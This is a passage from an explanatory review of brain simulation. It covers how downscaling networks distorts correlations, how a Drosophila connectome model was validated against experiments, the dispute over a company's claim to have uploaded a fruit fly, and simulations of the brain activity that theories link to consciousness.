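- The coefficient of variation measures irregularity. It is the standard deviation of the intervals between a neuron's spikes divided by their average. A neuron that fires every 15.9 ms scores 0, and one that fires completely at random scores about 1.
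- The correlation coefficient measures whether two neurons tend to fire together. The program counts each neuron's spikes in short windows, typically of 2 ms, and calculates how closely the two sets of counts rise and fall together. Independent neurons score about 0 and neurons with identical spikes score 1.

Each measure gives a distribution of values across the neurons or pairs of neurons in a population, and researchers compare whole distributions, not just their averages. Dasbach and colleagues use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov score, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60 per cent of neurons fire fewer than three spikes a second in one run and 50 per cent do in another, the gap at that point is 0.1.

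Some difference in activity between the simplified and original networks is inevitable, because the microcircuit's wiring is random and each seed (the starting number for the random-number generator) gives a different network. Dasbach and colleagues argue that only features shared by all such networks count as predictions of the model. By their standard, an approximation introduces a significant error only if it changes the activity statistics more than a new seed does.

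Lindqvist and Podobas ran a test of this kind on the programmable chip. Its single-precision runs differed from NEST runs with the same seed much less than two NEST runs with different seeds differed from each other. This is good evidence that single precision, about seven digits, is enough for the microcircuit's general behaviour.

The comparison is weaker evidence about correlations because it used only nine seconds of activity. Even independent neurons will seem slightly correlated in a short recording, just as two fair coins will agree slightly more or less than half the time over a limited number of flips. This accidental correlation is typically about 1/√n for n time windows. With 2 ms windows, it is about 0.015 for nine seconds of activity (4,500 windows) and 0.0015 for fifteen minutes. Real correlations in such networks are small, so noise can easily hide them in a short test. Senk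 and colleagues recommend simulating fifteen minutes of activity for accuracy tests and averaging results over at least ten seeds.

A new seed redraws every connection in the network, so an approximation can meet the seed standard by changing the activity less than a complete rewiring would. That is a sensible test for a model of a typical patch of cortex, but it would be far too lenient for an emulation of one animal's brain, where the modeller wants to preserve the particular wiring.

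### Shrinking a network

Storing numbers with fewer digits saves memory, but removing synapses saves much more. A modeller might give each neuron 1,000 inputs instead of 10,000 and make each input stronger to compensate. In *Scalability of asynchronous networks is limited by one-to-one mapping between effective connectivity*, van Albada, Helias and Diesmann (2014) worked out which features of the network's activity such a change can preserve.

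How often a neuron fires depends largely on the average of its total input and the size of the fluctuations around that average. Let K be the number of synapses a neuron receives (its in-degree) and J the strength of each one. If the inputs are independent, the average input from the network is proportional to JK, and the variance, which measures the fluctuations, is proportional to J²K. A modeller who reduces K can adjust J to keep either product constant, but not both. Making J proportional to 1/K preserves the average, while making it proportional to 1/√K preserves the size of the fluctuations.

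Suppose that K falls from 10,000 to 1,000 and that J starts at 0.1 mV.

| | Full network | Reduced, J ∝ 1/K | Reduced, J ∝ 1/√K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs per neuron, K | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strength of each, J (mV) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.316 |
| JK (mV) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 316 |
| J²K (mV²) | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

The 1/√K rule at first seems easier to repair. It already preserves the fluctuations in each neuron's input, and a constant current can restore the missing average. The firing rates are then roughly correct.

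But JK also determines how strongly each neuron responds when the rest of the network becomes more or less active. If every neuron briefly fires 10 per cent more often, the average input from the network rises by 10 per cent of JK, so the rise is less than a third as large when JK is 316 instead of 1,000. The added current cannot make up the difference because it stays the same whatever the network does. The reduced network therefore receives the right average input but has much weaker feedback.

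The name for this feedback strength is effective connectivity, written W. It measures how much a change in one population's activity changes the activity of another, or of the same one. To a good approximation

$$W = S \times J \times K$$

where S, the susceptibility, is how much a neuron's output changes for a small change in its input. S depends on the average and the fluctuations of the total input, so if the modeller keeps both of those constant, W changes in proportion to JK.

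### Why correlations reveal the feedback

Weaker feedback shows up in the correlations between neurons. For the simplest case, a single population of N on-off neurons with no transmission delays, van Albada and colleagues derive the average covariance between two neurons, a measure of how their activity varies together, when the second is observed a time Δ after the first:

$$c(\Delta) = \frac{a}{N(1-W)}\,e^{-(1-W)\Delta/\tau} - \frac{a}{N}\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

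Here a is the variance of a single neuron's activity and τ is the neuron's time constant. The covariance combines two exponential decays, one with time constant τ and the other with time constant τ/(1 − W), which depends on the feedback.

If τ = 10 ms and W = −4, the feedback-dependent part fades with a time constant of 10/5, or 2 ms. W is negative because extra activity leads to inhibition, which brings the activity back down. If the modeller reduces K tenfold under the 1/√K rule, W becomes about −1.26 and the time constant rises to about 4.4 ms. Disturbances then last more than twice as long, although every neuron still fires at the same average rate.

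Conversely, someone who knew τ and measured a decay of 2 ms could conclude that W was −4, because no other value gives that time course. Van Albada and colleagues show that the same holds for networks with several populations and with delays, except in special cases such as networks with certain symmetries. Outside these cases, correlations and effective connectivity determine each other, so a modeller who wants to keep the correlations has to keep the effective connectivity too.

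### How far K can fall

Only the 1/K rule meets this requirement while allowing the average and the fluctuations of the input to stay the same. In the example, the rule raises J²K from 100 to 1,000, so each neuron's input from the network fluctuates too much. The modeller has to compensate by reducing the random input from outside the network by 900 in these units. That is possible only if the outside input originally contributed at least 900, or 90 per cent of the total.

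In general, the smallest fraction to which K can fall is

$$\frac{\text{variance from inside the network}}{\text{total variance}}$$

For the microcircuit this fraction is about 0.9, so a modeller can remove only about a tenth of the inputs before the method fails. A network that gets no random input from outside can't lose any synapses without changing its average activity, its correlations, or both. Many teams replace the microcircuit's random outside input with a constant current to save computing time. This leaves the full-size network's activity statistics intact, but it removes the variance that a modeller would need to reduce when shrinking the network.

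Van Albada and colleagues tested their prediction by simulating the microcircuit with 90 per cent of its inputs. Under the 1/K rule, the correlations stayed very close to those of the full network. Under the 1/√K rule, their size and time course changed, even after this small reduction. The 1/K rule also worked in simpler networks with half their inputs, whether the neurons fired about 3 or about 30 times a second.

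In their most striking example, they enlarged a network of inhibitory integrate-and-fire neurons from 10,000 to 50,000, keeping the connection probability the same, so K also grew fivefold. They adjusted the outside input so that the total input kept the same average and fluctuations. With J proportional to 1/K, the larger network's correlations matched the original's. With J proportional to 1/√K, JK grew by a factor of about 2.2, and the whole network began to oscillate.

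The oscillation comes from strong feedback combined with a delay. When the neurons happen to fire a little more than usual, they inhibit one another more strongly 1 ms later. If the inhibition is strong enough, activity falls further below normal than it had risen above it. The neurons then receive too little inhibition and fire too much, and the swings grow. The smaller network had the same kind of neurons and the same delay, but its feedback was too weak for this to happen. Reducing a network under the 1/√K rule can remove an oscillation that the full network has.

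Removing neurons distorts a network's activity less than removing synapses does. If the number of neurons (N) and the number of inputs to each neuron (K) both fall by half, and synaptic strength (J) scales as 1/K, the correlations double in size but keep their time course, so a researcher can estimate the original values by halving them. This correction fails when N falls much further than K, because the remaining neurons then share many of their inputs, which makes them fire together.

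The result also affects models that were not designed to shrink a network. Van Albada and colleagues point out that any model which replaces some of the brain's connections with outside input is in some sense reduced. The rat cortex model described earlier, for example, replaces 66 per cent of its synapses with tuned noise. There may be good reasons for such a replacement, but correct firing rates alone are poor evidence that a model's correlations are right. Brain-scan signals and the electrical fields around groups of neurons depend on both rates and correlations, so errors in the correlations can affect those signals too. Van Albada and colleagues recommend checking the results of a reduced model against one close to natural size, though they do not conclude that every model must be full-sized.

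### When the averages are enough

The microcircuit has as many neurons and synapses as the real circuit, so it avoids these problems. But a network can pass the microcircuit's standard tests with surprisingly little of what the microcircuit contains.

Each excitatory synapse in the model has its own strength. For most connections the strengths are random, with an average of 87.8 pA and a standard deviation of 8.8 pA, or 10 per cent of the average. Dasbach and colleagues asked how many different values the network needs. They replaced each strength with the nearest of a few allowed values and left everything else unchanged, including the connections, the delays and the starting voltages.

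A careless choice of values distorted the activity. If the modeller takes the range within five standard deviations of the average, splits it in half, and uses the midpoint of each half, every synapse has a strength of either 66 or 110 pA, and the standard deviation of the strengths is two and a half times the original. Values of 79 and 97 pA preserve the original standard deviation. In a version of the microcircuit where all neurons in a population have the same number of inputs, the activity statistics stayed correct only when the replacement values preserved the average and variance of the total input.

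In the original microcircuit, the number of inputs varies from neuron to neuron. Dasbach and colleagues set every synapse in this network to the average strength for its type, and the firing rates, irregularity and correlations did not change.

Random variation in the number of synapses hides small differences in their strength. If a neuron receives K synapses on average from some population, the actual number typically differs from K by about √K. This changes the neuron's total input by about J√K, where J is the average synaptic strength. Differences of 10 per cent between individual strengths mostly cancel out over K synapses and change the total by only about 0.1 × J√K, a tenth as much.

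The program doesn't need to store the connections either. One team in the survey by Senk and colleagues ran the microcircuit on a cluster of programmable chips using the memory-saving method mentioned earlier, which regenerates the connections and their strengths from a random-number formula. The formula gives the same result each time, so the network still has definite wiring, with the same statistics as the original's. But strengths generated this way cannot change with experience. Senk and colleagues accept such shortcuts in speed tests if researchers declare them, but would prefer systems that could also represent learning, since spike-based learning rules interact directly with correlations.

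A mean-field model simplifies the network most, because it has no individual neurons. It describes the microcircuit as eight populations, each with an average activity, and represents the feedback between them with at most 64 values of effective connectivity instead of some 0.3 billion synapses. Senk and colleagues report that such a model reproduces the first- and second-order statistics of the population activity, which are the average rates and how activity varies together over time. They conclude that describing activity at this level does not require simulating every neuron and synapse. So far, only direct simulation has produced the full distributions, such as how many neurons in a population fire rarely and how many fire often.

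A simulation can match a network's activity statistics without keeping the causal relations between individual neurons. In the original microcircuit, a spike in one neuron sends current to a particular set of others and can make some of them fire. The version with averaged strengths keeps those links but makes them equally strong within each type. The mean-field model has no links between individual neurons, yet it still reproduces the population averages and correlations.

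Because correlations and effective connectivity determine each other, a model with the right correlations probably has about the right feedback between whole populations. But effective connectivity, W, is a product of S, J and K, so many weak synapses can give the same value as fewer strong ones. Many different patterns of connections between individual neurons can also give the same value.

A researcher would have to intervene in a simulation to find out whether it has kept the finer causal links, for example by making one neuron fire many times and recording which others respond. This test can't be done in a mean-field model, which doesn't represent individual neurons. Whether losing these links would matter for experience depends on how much causal detail experience requires.

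## Does lifelike behaviour show that a brain has been copied?

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is a good animal for testing whether a simulation has kept the causal links between individual neurons, because researchers have a connectome of its brain and can switch chosen neurons on or off in living flies. In March 2026 a company announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and released a video of a simulated fly walking, grooming itself and eating.

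### From a wiring map to a working model

The company started from a brain model published two years earlier. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of a female fly's brain. The map supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each. To decide which neurons excite and which inhibit, the modellers used predictions of the transmitter that each neuron releases. They counted neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory, including the few that release dopamine or serotonin. The strength of a connection is then

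$$w = \pm\,(\text{number of synapses}) \times 0.275\ \text{mV}$$

Every neuron follows the same equation with the same settings. Each rests at −52 mV, fires at −45 mV and affects its targets 1.8 ms later. These values came from earlier work on flies, so the 0.275 mV was the only free parameter. The modellers chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a particular feeding neuron at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

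A spike at a single excitatory synapse raises the neuron's voltage by only about 0.04 mV, because the 0.275 mV is added to an input that fades with a time constant of 5 ms, while the membrane responds with a time constant of 20 ms. A resting neuron therefore needs spikes at roughly 160 excitatory synapses at once to fire.

The model has the usual gaps of fixed point-neuron models, and in it, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it. Inhibition can't reduce the firing of a silent neuron, so the model misses any effect that depends on quieting a cell that was active before the stimulus. Shiu and colleagues did not expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate, and instead looked at how activity changed between conditions.

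### Predictions about feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. When the modellers activated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side, MN9 fired more strongly on the opposite side. This fits the behaviour of real flies, which bend the proboscis towards the food.

The modellers then shuffled the connection strengths at random. MN9 fired in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 shuffled networks. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the real wiring, because the modellers had set the free parameter to make this response strong. Still, it is good evidence that the path from sugar to MN9 depends on the fly's actual connections.

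Their largest test used optogenetics, which involves giving chosen neurons a light-sensitive channel so that light makes them fire. They activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for the movement that MN9 controls. They compared the results with the model's response to stimulating the same types 50 times a second.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
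|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

Some of the smaller tests were harder to pass by luck. The model predicted that activating a little-understood class of taste neurons, thought to attract flies to weak salt, would suppress feeding, but not enough to overcome the response to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues activated these neurons in living flies and confirmed both predictions.

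The grooming circuit provided an even better test. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same neuron, aBN1, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly excite aBN1, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Judging by synapse counts alone, both groups should excite it, but in the model three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect.

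The model wrongly predicted that activating a cell type called Phantom would not extend the proboscis. Phantom is inhibitory, and it may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron that normally suppresses the feeding circuit. In the model that neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. The model also failed to predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out.

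### What the 91 and 95 per cent measure

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of their model's predictions, and 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Of these, 106 were predictions about optogenetic tests, and the model got 101 of them right, or about 95 per cent. Its accuracy on the other 58 was 84 per cent.

The optogenetic score is less impressive than it sounds, because most neurons have nothing to do with extending the proboscis. Predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87 per cent. The stronger evidence for the model is that it identified 10 of the 14 types that do cause the movement, with only one false alarm.

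Human Progress quotes Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, as saying that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", and Futurism reported that figure as the researchers' finding. It may come from the optogenetic tests, although Shiu and colleagues report that result only as above 90 per cent. When they do give 95 per cent, it is for how often two versions of the model agreed. For example, when they made every synapse 30 per cent stronger, 95 per cent of the predictions stayed the same, and 88 per cent matched the experiments.

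Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the uploaded fly "has 91% behavior accuracy". But that figure comes from a brain model without a body, and mostly measures how well the model predicted whether particular neurons affect feeding. It doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly's walking, grooming or foraging resembles a real fly's.

### How Eon's virtual fly works

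Philip Shiu now works at Eon Systems. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post published two days after the announcement, describes the fly as a combination of existing models. Its brain is Shiu's network, and its body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics program calculates the forces on the body.

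The brain and body exchange signals every 15 ms of simulated time. The program activates taste neurons in the brain model if a leg touches sugar, and touch neurons if virtual dust collects on the antennae. It then calculates the brain's response and reads the activity of a few output neurons. One sets forward speed, two control steering, others start grooming, and a neuron called MN9 starts feeding. The body moves for 15 ms, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

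Most of these outputs are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A real fly has more than 1,000 of them, and its nerve cord turns their signals into leg movements. Eon's fly has no nerve cord and instead uses controllers trained to imitate the movements of real flies. The brain model can signal for more speed or a left turn, but the controllers determine how the six legs move without the fly falling over. Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals.

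In the technical post, Eon's engineers say they chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and they call these choices somewhat arbitrary. They added a separate model of the fly's visual system, but describe its activity as "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour. The simulated fly cannot learn, and hunger doesn't change its responses. Eon also warns against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

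### The dispute over "uploading"

The announcement was much bolder. Andregg called the simulation "a real uploaded animal" and wrote that nobody knows what its experience is, but that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously and wants to give the fly a rich environment. When a reporter from The Verge asked whether he stood by the claim, he went further and said that Eon and its academic partners believe the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" and can smell, see and taste (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026).

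The technical post gives little support for this. If the visual activity barely affects what the fly does, its behaviour is no evidence that it sees. In this system, tasting means that contact with virtual sugar activates certain simulated neurons, and whether any experience goes with that is the point in dispute. Gizmodo reports Eon's more general view that a simulation reproducing every neuron's firing perfectly would be conscious. Even if that is true, it doesn't apply to this model, because its makers doubt its firing rates.

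Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, had urged the company not to claim without very good evidence that it had uploaded a fly. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), he later accused it of trying to "steal that future victory" from the scientists who will one day do it.

In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that a body with built-in walking controllers can hide a brain model's mistakes. If the model sends a badly timed signal, the controllers still turn it into a normal step. A simple environment can also hide mistakes, since there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Carboncopies suggests that even a random signal generator could produce fly-like behaviour in such a system.

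The walking movements come from the controllers, so they are weak evidence that a brain has been copied. The choice of when to eat is stronger evidence, because the 2024 model's response to sugar almost always disappeared when the modellers shuffled its connections. A simulated body with a scrambled brain would probably walk just as smoothly but fail to eat when it reached the food.

Other critics objected to the missing biology. Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, and that its model lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. The model does include rough versions of both, based on predicted transmitters and synapse counts, but nobody has measured the actual strengths. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejected the phrase "uploaded animal" because brain emulation leaves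 out the rest of the animal. The system also doesn't copy any individual fly, since its parts come from several animals.

Andregg replied that he doesn't see uploading as all or nothing, and described different levels of upload. He conceded that the fly is not a perfect replica and said that Eon had never claimed it was. Shiu, who was more cautious, agrees in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and says he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" fits the technical post well. Andregg is right that copying can come in degrees, but if a few output neurons and borrowed walking controllers are enough for an upload, people can learn very little from the word about how much of the animal has been copied.

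### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, researchers at the University of Washington released a deliberately absurd simulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* to the body of a fly and trained the combination to walk.

The researchers began with the connectome of the worm's 302 neurons. Most of these don't fire spikes, so they gave each one an activity level that varies smoothly. As in the fly model, the number of synapses determines the strength of each connection, and the transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits.

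The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles were changing. The researchers fed random mixtures of these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They did not try to match the signals to what each neuron detects in a real worm, so a neuron that normally detects chemicals might receive signals from the fly's knee.

An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 motors in the fly's legs. The researchers trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, until the legs followed movements recorded from real flies. They left the worm's neural connections unchanged.

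The result walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. The worm's neurons became active in a regular rhythm because the stepping legs sent them rhythmic signals. A fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total, yet someone who saw only the video and the neural activity might think a brain was generating the walk.

The experiment shows that a trained interface and a realistic body can produce realistic walking even when the nervous system between them belongs to another species. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a simulated brain resembles the animal's. Brunton and colleagues don't consider the model an emulation, because an emulation would have to preserve the biological meaning of its parts.

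The sphinx does not reproduce Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon's post describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. The sphinx does not undermine the 2024 brain model either, because that model had no trained interface to correct its mistakes and made predictions that the modellers checked in living flies.

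*eLife* published *The digital sphinx* with an assessment that called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid. Reviewers also identified gaps. Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's, but they did not test one. One reviewer asked them to try a random network, a shuffled worm connectome and some other simple system.

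Two reviewers questioned whether the worm's wiring was as irrelevant as it seemed. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so training may have made use of a real rhythm-producing circuit in that wiring. If so, walking might be unusually easy to transfer, while navigating by sight could be much harder. One of the reviewers also asked how the researchers would have recognised that the model was meaningless if they had not designed it that way.

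### Better tests of a copied brain

Researchers could test whether the behaviour depends on the fly's wiring by running Eon's fly with a shuffled connectome, a random network or the worm's nervous system, and giving each version the same amount of training and tuning. If these versions walk, groom and feed as well as the original, the behaviour is not evidence that the fly's brain has been copied. Eon's post reports no such comparison. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

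Changing the task can also show that a model has learned only one performance. In September 2026, Janelia released a connectome of a male fly, which set off a wave of demonstrations in which "fly brains" played video games. Mineault (2026) examined how they worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The virtual fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single track, made little use of what it saw, and could not play other tracks. Mineault concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

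Stimulating or silencing particular neurons tests the causal links more directly. The best predictions to test are those a person could not guess from synapse counts or from how rarely a movement occurs. In the grooming circuit, for example, the model predicts that silencing the three inhibitory neurons would allow the second group of touch neurons to excite aBN1. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested this in a living fly.

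Walking could be tested in a similar way. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, looked for a circuit that produces a walking rhythm without rhythmic input. The sphinx's worm neurons, by contrast, received rhythmic input from its legs. Experimenters can check whether disabling the same circuit in a real fly disrupts its steps. The male connectome should help, because it includes the nerve cord as well as the brain. Greg Jefferis, who helped lead the project, told HHMI Janelia that it allows researchers to get "from eyes to legs in one go". A model that used this wiring to move the legs would depend much less on trained controllers.

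Activity inside the brain is a stricter test than movement. The Transmitter reports that a simulation of the fly's visual system accurately predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different images. The Carboncopies Foundation wants emulations to pass many more such tests, including whether the neurons that track a fly's heading behave as they do in the animal and whether activity matches when the fly is doing nothing in particular. Even in an excellent copy, individual spikes would increasingly differ from the animal's, so researchers would have to compare responses and patterns of activity instead.

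Recordings from other flies can show only that a model resembles a typical fly. To show that it copies a particular fly, researchers would need to record that fly's activity and then map its brain. They could also train the fly to avoid an odour before they preserve and scan its brain. A simulation that had captured the memory would avoid the odour without being trained.

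## Can simulations reproduce the brain activity that theories link to consciousness?

The tests proposed for the virtual fly would show how closely a simulation resembles an animal's brain in general. Several theories of consciousness link experience to a particular kind of brain activity, so modellers can also look for that activity in a simulation. They found some of it years ago in networks far smaller than a fly's brain.

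### The global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has many specialised processors, which work unconsciously and in parallel, and one shared "workspace" with a small capacity. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, where all the processors can use it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this idea into global neuronal workspace theory. In their version, the workspace consists of neurons whose long fibres connect distant areas of the cortex, especially in the frontal and parietal lobes.

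The theory mainly concerns conscious access, the ability to report a stimulus, reason about it and act on it. Its central event is ignition, the sudden, self-sustaining spread of activity across distant brain areas. A very weak stimulus sends a wave of activity up through the sensory areas, and the wave dies away. A slightly stronger one excites the higher areas enough for them to excite the lower areas in return, and this loop continues after the stimulus has ended. According to the theory, the stimulus becomes conscious at ignition.

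### Ignition in 960 neurons

In 2003 Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Changeux used a small network of this kind to simulate the attentional blink, in which people watching a rapid series of images often miss a second target if it appears within about 400 ms of the first. Dehaene (2026) said in a lecture that they lose all awareness of the second target, but only if they consciously saw the first. In the simulation, the first stimulus ignited the workspace and inhibited its competitors, so the second briefly could not ignite it.

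*Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) studies a similar network in more detail. The network is built from columns of 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons, each representing a small piece of cortex and the part of the thalamus that supplies its input. It has four levels of areas, from sensory to high-level, with two columns at each level, one for each of two possible stimuli. Its 960 neurons, about an eightieth as many as in the cortical microcircuit, are integrate-and-fire neurons with a few extra currents, including one that gradually quiets a cell that keeps firing. Signals travel up the levels through fast synapses, modelled on AMPA receptors, whose effect fades with a time constant of 2.4 ms, and back down through slow synapses, modelled on NMDA receptors, with a time constant of 40 ms.

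Dehaene and Changeux modelled a stimulus as a pulse of current into the thalamic neurons at the lowest level. When they stimulated one isolated column, it stayed active only about as long as the pulse. In the full network, a short pulse sent a single wave up the levels, but a pulse above a critical length set off activity that reverberated through all four levels for 200 to 300 ms. Neurons at the lowest level then fired in two bursts, the first caused by the stimulus and the second by feedback from higher levels. Disabling the top-down connections eliminated only the second burst.

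The shortest pulse that could ignite the network depended on a current representing the neuromodulators that keep a brain awake. When the current was high, 5 ms could be enough. At a lower current the pulse had to last 15 ms, and at a still lower one, more than 30 ms. When the current was weaker than that, even long and intense stimuli failed to ignite the network.

Near the threshold, the second burst was usually either strong or almost absent across 100 runs with the same 15 ms pulse. Small differences in the network's own rhythm when the pulse arrived helped determine which occurred. The network could also ignite without any stimulus. A stimulus for the other column during such an episode produced only a brief upward wave. Dehaene and Changeux compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task overlook something in plain view.

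These results are good evidence that feedback between simple neurons can produce a sharp threshold. They are weaker evidence about timing, because the activity's duration of 200 to 300 ms depended on the current that quiets active cells. Without that current, the activity continued more or less forever. Dehaene and Changeux also call the network artificial and do not expect it to reproduce the exact properties of any real network.

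### Ignition in a model of the macaque cortex

In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), including Dehaene and Sergent, looked for ignition in a model of 40 areas of the macaque cortex, with connection strengths taken from anatomical measurements. Each area has two excitatory populations and one inhibitory population, for a total of 120. Like the mean-field models described earlier, the model has no individual neurons.

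The simulated task imitates experiments in which monkeys report whether they saw a faint stimulus. The program injects a small current for 50 ms into V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Activity in V1 rises roughly in proportion to the current and soon returns to normal. The response in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is all or none. After about 200 ms, activity there either reaches about 40 spikes a second or sinks back to 5 or fewer, and the high level is the same for weak and strong stimuli.

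The model has no output for reporting a stimulus, so Klatzmann and colleagues counted a stimulus as detected if one prefrontal area, 9/46d, kept firing at more than 15 spikes a second. By this measure, detections followed an S-shaped curve as the current increased, as they do in monkeys and people.

To explain the all-or-none response, the modellers reduced the network to a single area described by two numbers, one for excitation and one for inhibition. Without a stimulus, this circuit has two stable states, with excitation near 0 or near 0.5, and a tipping point between them at about 0.2. A stimulus temporarily removes the low state, a change in the number of stable states called a bifurcation. Excitation then starts to climb, at a speed that varies with random noise. When the stimulus ends, the low state returns. If excitation has passed 0.2 by then, it continues to the high state; otherwise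 it falls back. A stronger stimulus makes excitation more likely to pass the tipping point in time.

Some of the model's agreement with recordings comes from tuning. Klatzmann and colleagues fitted it to give area 9/46d two stable states and chose settings that kept sustained activity out of the sensory areas. The model's timing is only roughly right. In people listening for faint sounds, trials separate into high and low activity after about 250 ms, but in the model they separate after about 100 ms.

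The strongest evidence for the model comes from measurements of receptors in the cortex. The settings that produced realistic ignition implied that NMDA receptors should make up a smaller share of the receptors in higher areas than in sensory ones. Measurements from 109 regions of the macaque cortex show this gradient, with a correlation of −0.81 between a region's NMDA share and its place in the hierarchy. The modellers had not used the gradient to choose their settings, although the measurements already existed and studies of human tissue had suggested the same pattern.

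Researchers disagree about whether ignition in the frontal lobes reflects perception or preparation to report it. Klatzmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did not have to report anything. Activity in areas that prepare movements disappeared, but other frontal and parietal areas still showed the all-or-none pattern. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* also found more high-frequency prefrontal activity when people noticed a barely visible pattern, in a task designed to minimise the effects of movement. Ignition is therefore fairly well supported as a sign of conscious access in human brains, but this doesn't show that every system that ignites is conscious.

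### Feedback within the visual areas

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires less than a global workspace for consciousness. According to Lamme, a visual experience arises when higher areas send signals back to lower ones. He suggests that feedback within the visual areas may be enough for an experience that the person cannot report. Recordings from awake monkeys by Lamme and others support a link between seeing and a late rise in V1 activity.

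The 2005 network produces this kind of late rise as the second burst at its lowest level. Dehaene and Changeux describe the network as a partial implementation of Lamme's hypothesis. But the network cannot show which theory is right, because its feedback and global ignition occur together. A better test would need a model in which the visual areas reverberate while the frontal areas stay quiet, and experiments on what people experience when their brains do the same.

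In the macaque model, V1 activity shows almost no late rise and is nearly the same whether or not the model detects the stimulus. Feedback from higher areas tends to inhibit the sensory ones. Klatzmann and colleagues note that recordings differ on late activity in early sensory areas, and suggest that it may appear only when a task requires fine visual detail. Their model has the activity that matters for workspace theory but lacks the activity prominent in Lamme's recordings, so it would be misleading to call it a simulation of "the" neural signature of consciousness.

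### Two input zones in one neuron

Some theories place the key mechanism inside single cells. In 2020, Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum proposed one based on pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. These cells have two input zones. The basal dendrites, near the cell body, mostly receive signals coming up from the senses. The apical dendrites, at the end of a long trunk, mostly receive feedback. In *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) summarise the theory as the claim that consciousness depends on how dendrites combine these two streams.

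Ion channels in the dendrites couple them to the cell body. Strong input to a small stretch of dendrite can set off a local spike. This makes a longer calcium spike more likely, and the calcium spike spreads to the cell body. Klatzmann and colleagues mention two findings that connect this process with consciousness: the coupling weakens under anaesthesia, and activity in the apical dendrites of certain cells in the touch area is closely associated with detecting a stimulus.

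A point neuron cannot show this coupling. If its threshold is 15 mV above rest, and sensory input and feedback each raise its voltage by 10 mV, the two together make it fire, but so would 20 mV of sensory input alone. In a pyramidal neuron, the two inputs together can produce a burst of spikes that sensory input alone would not.

A modeller could represent this mechanism with as few as two compartments if the apical one had suitable ion channels, but not with hundreds of compartments that lacked them. The mouse cortex model on Fugaku probably misses the mechanism because its dendrites are mostly passive. The smaller rat model is a more promising place to look for it.

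Workspace theory and the dendritic theory may be compatible, since ignition in a real brain could depend on this coupling. The review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* quotes Dehaene and Changeux as describing ignition in their simulations as a "depolarization of layer II/III apical dendrites", meaning a rise in voltage there. But the neurons in the 2005 network have no dendrites, so for that simulation the phrase can only be an interpretation of what the simulated currents would correspond to in a brain. The network still ignites, which shows that ignition can occur without the mechanism that Aru and his colleagues consider essential.

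### Electromagnetic fields

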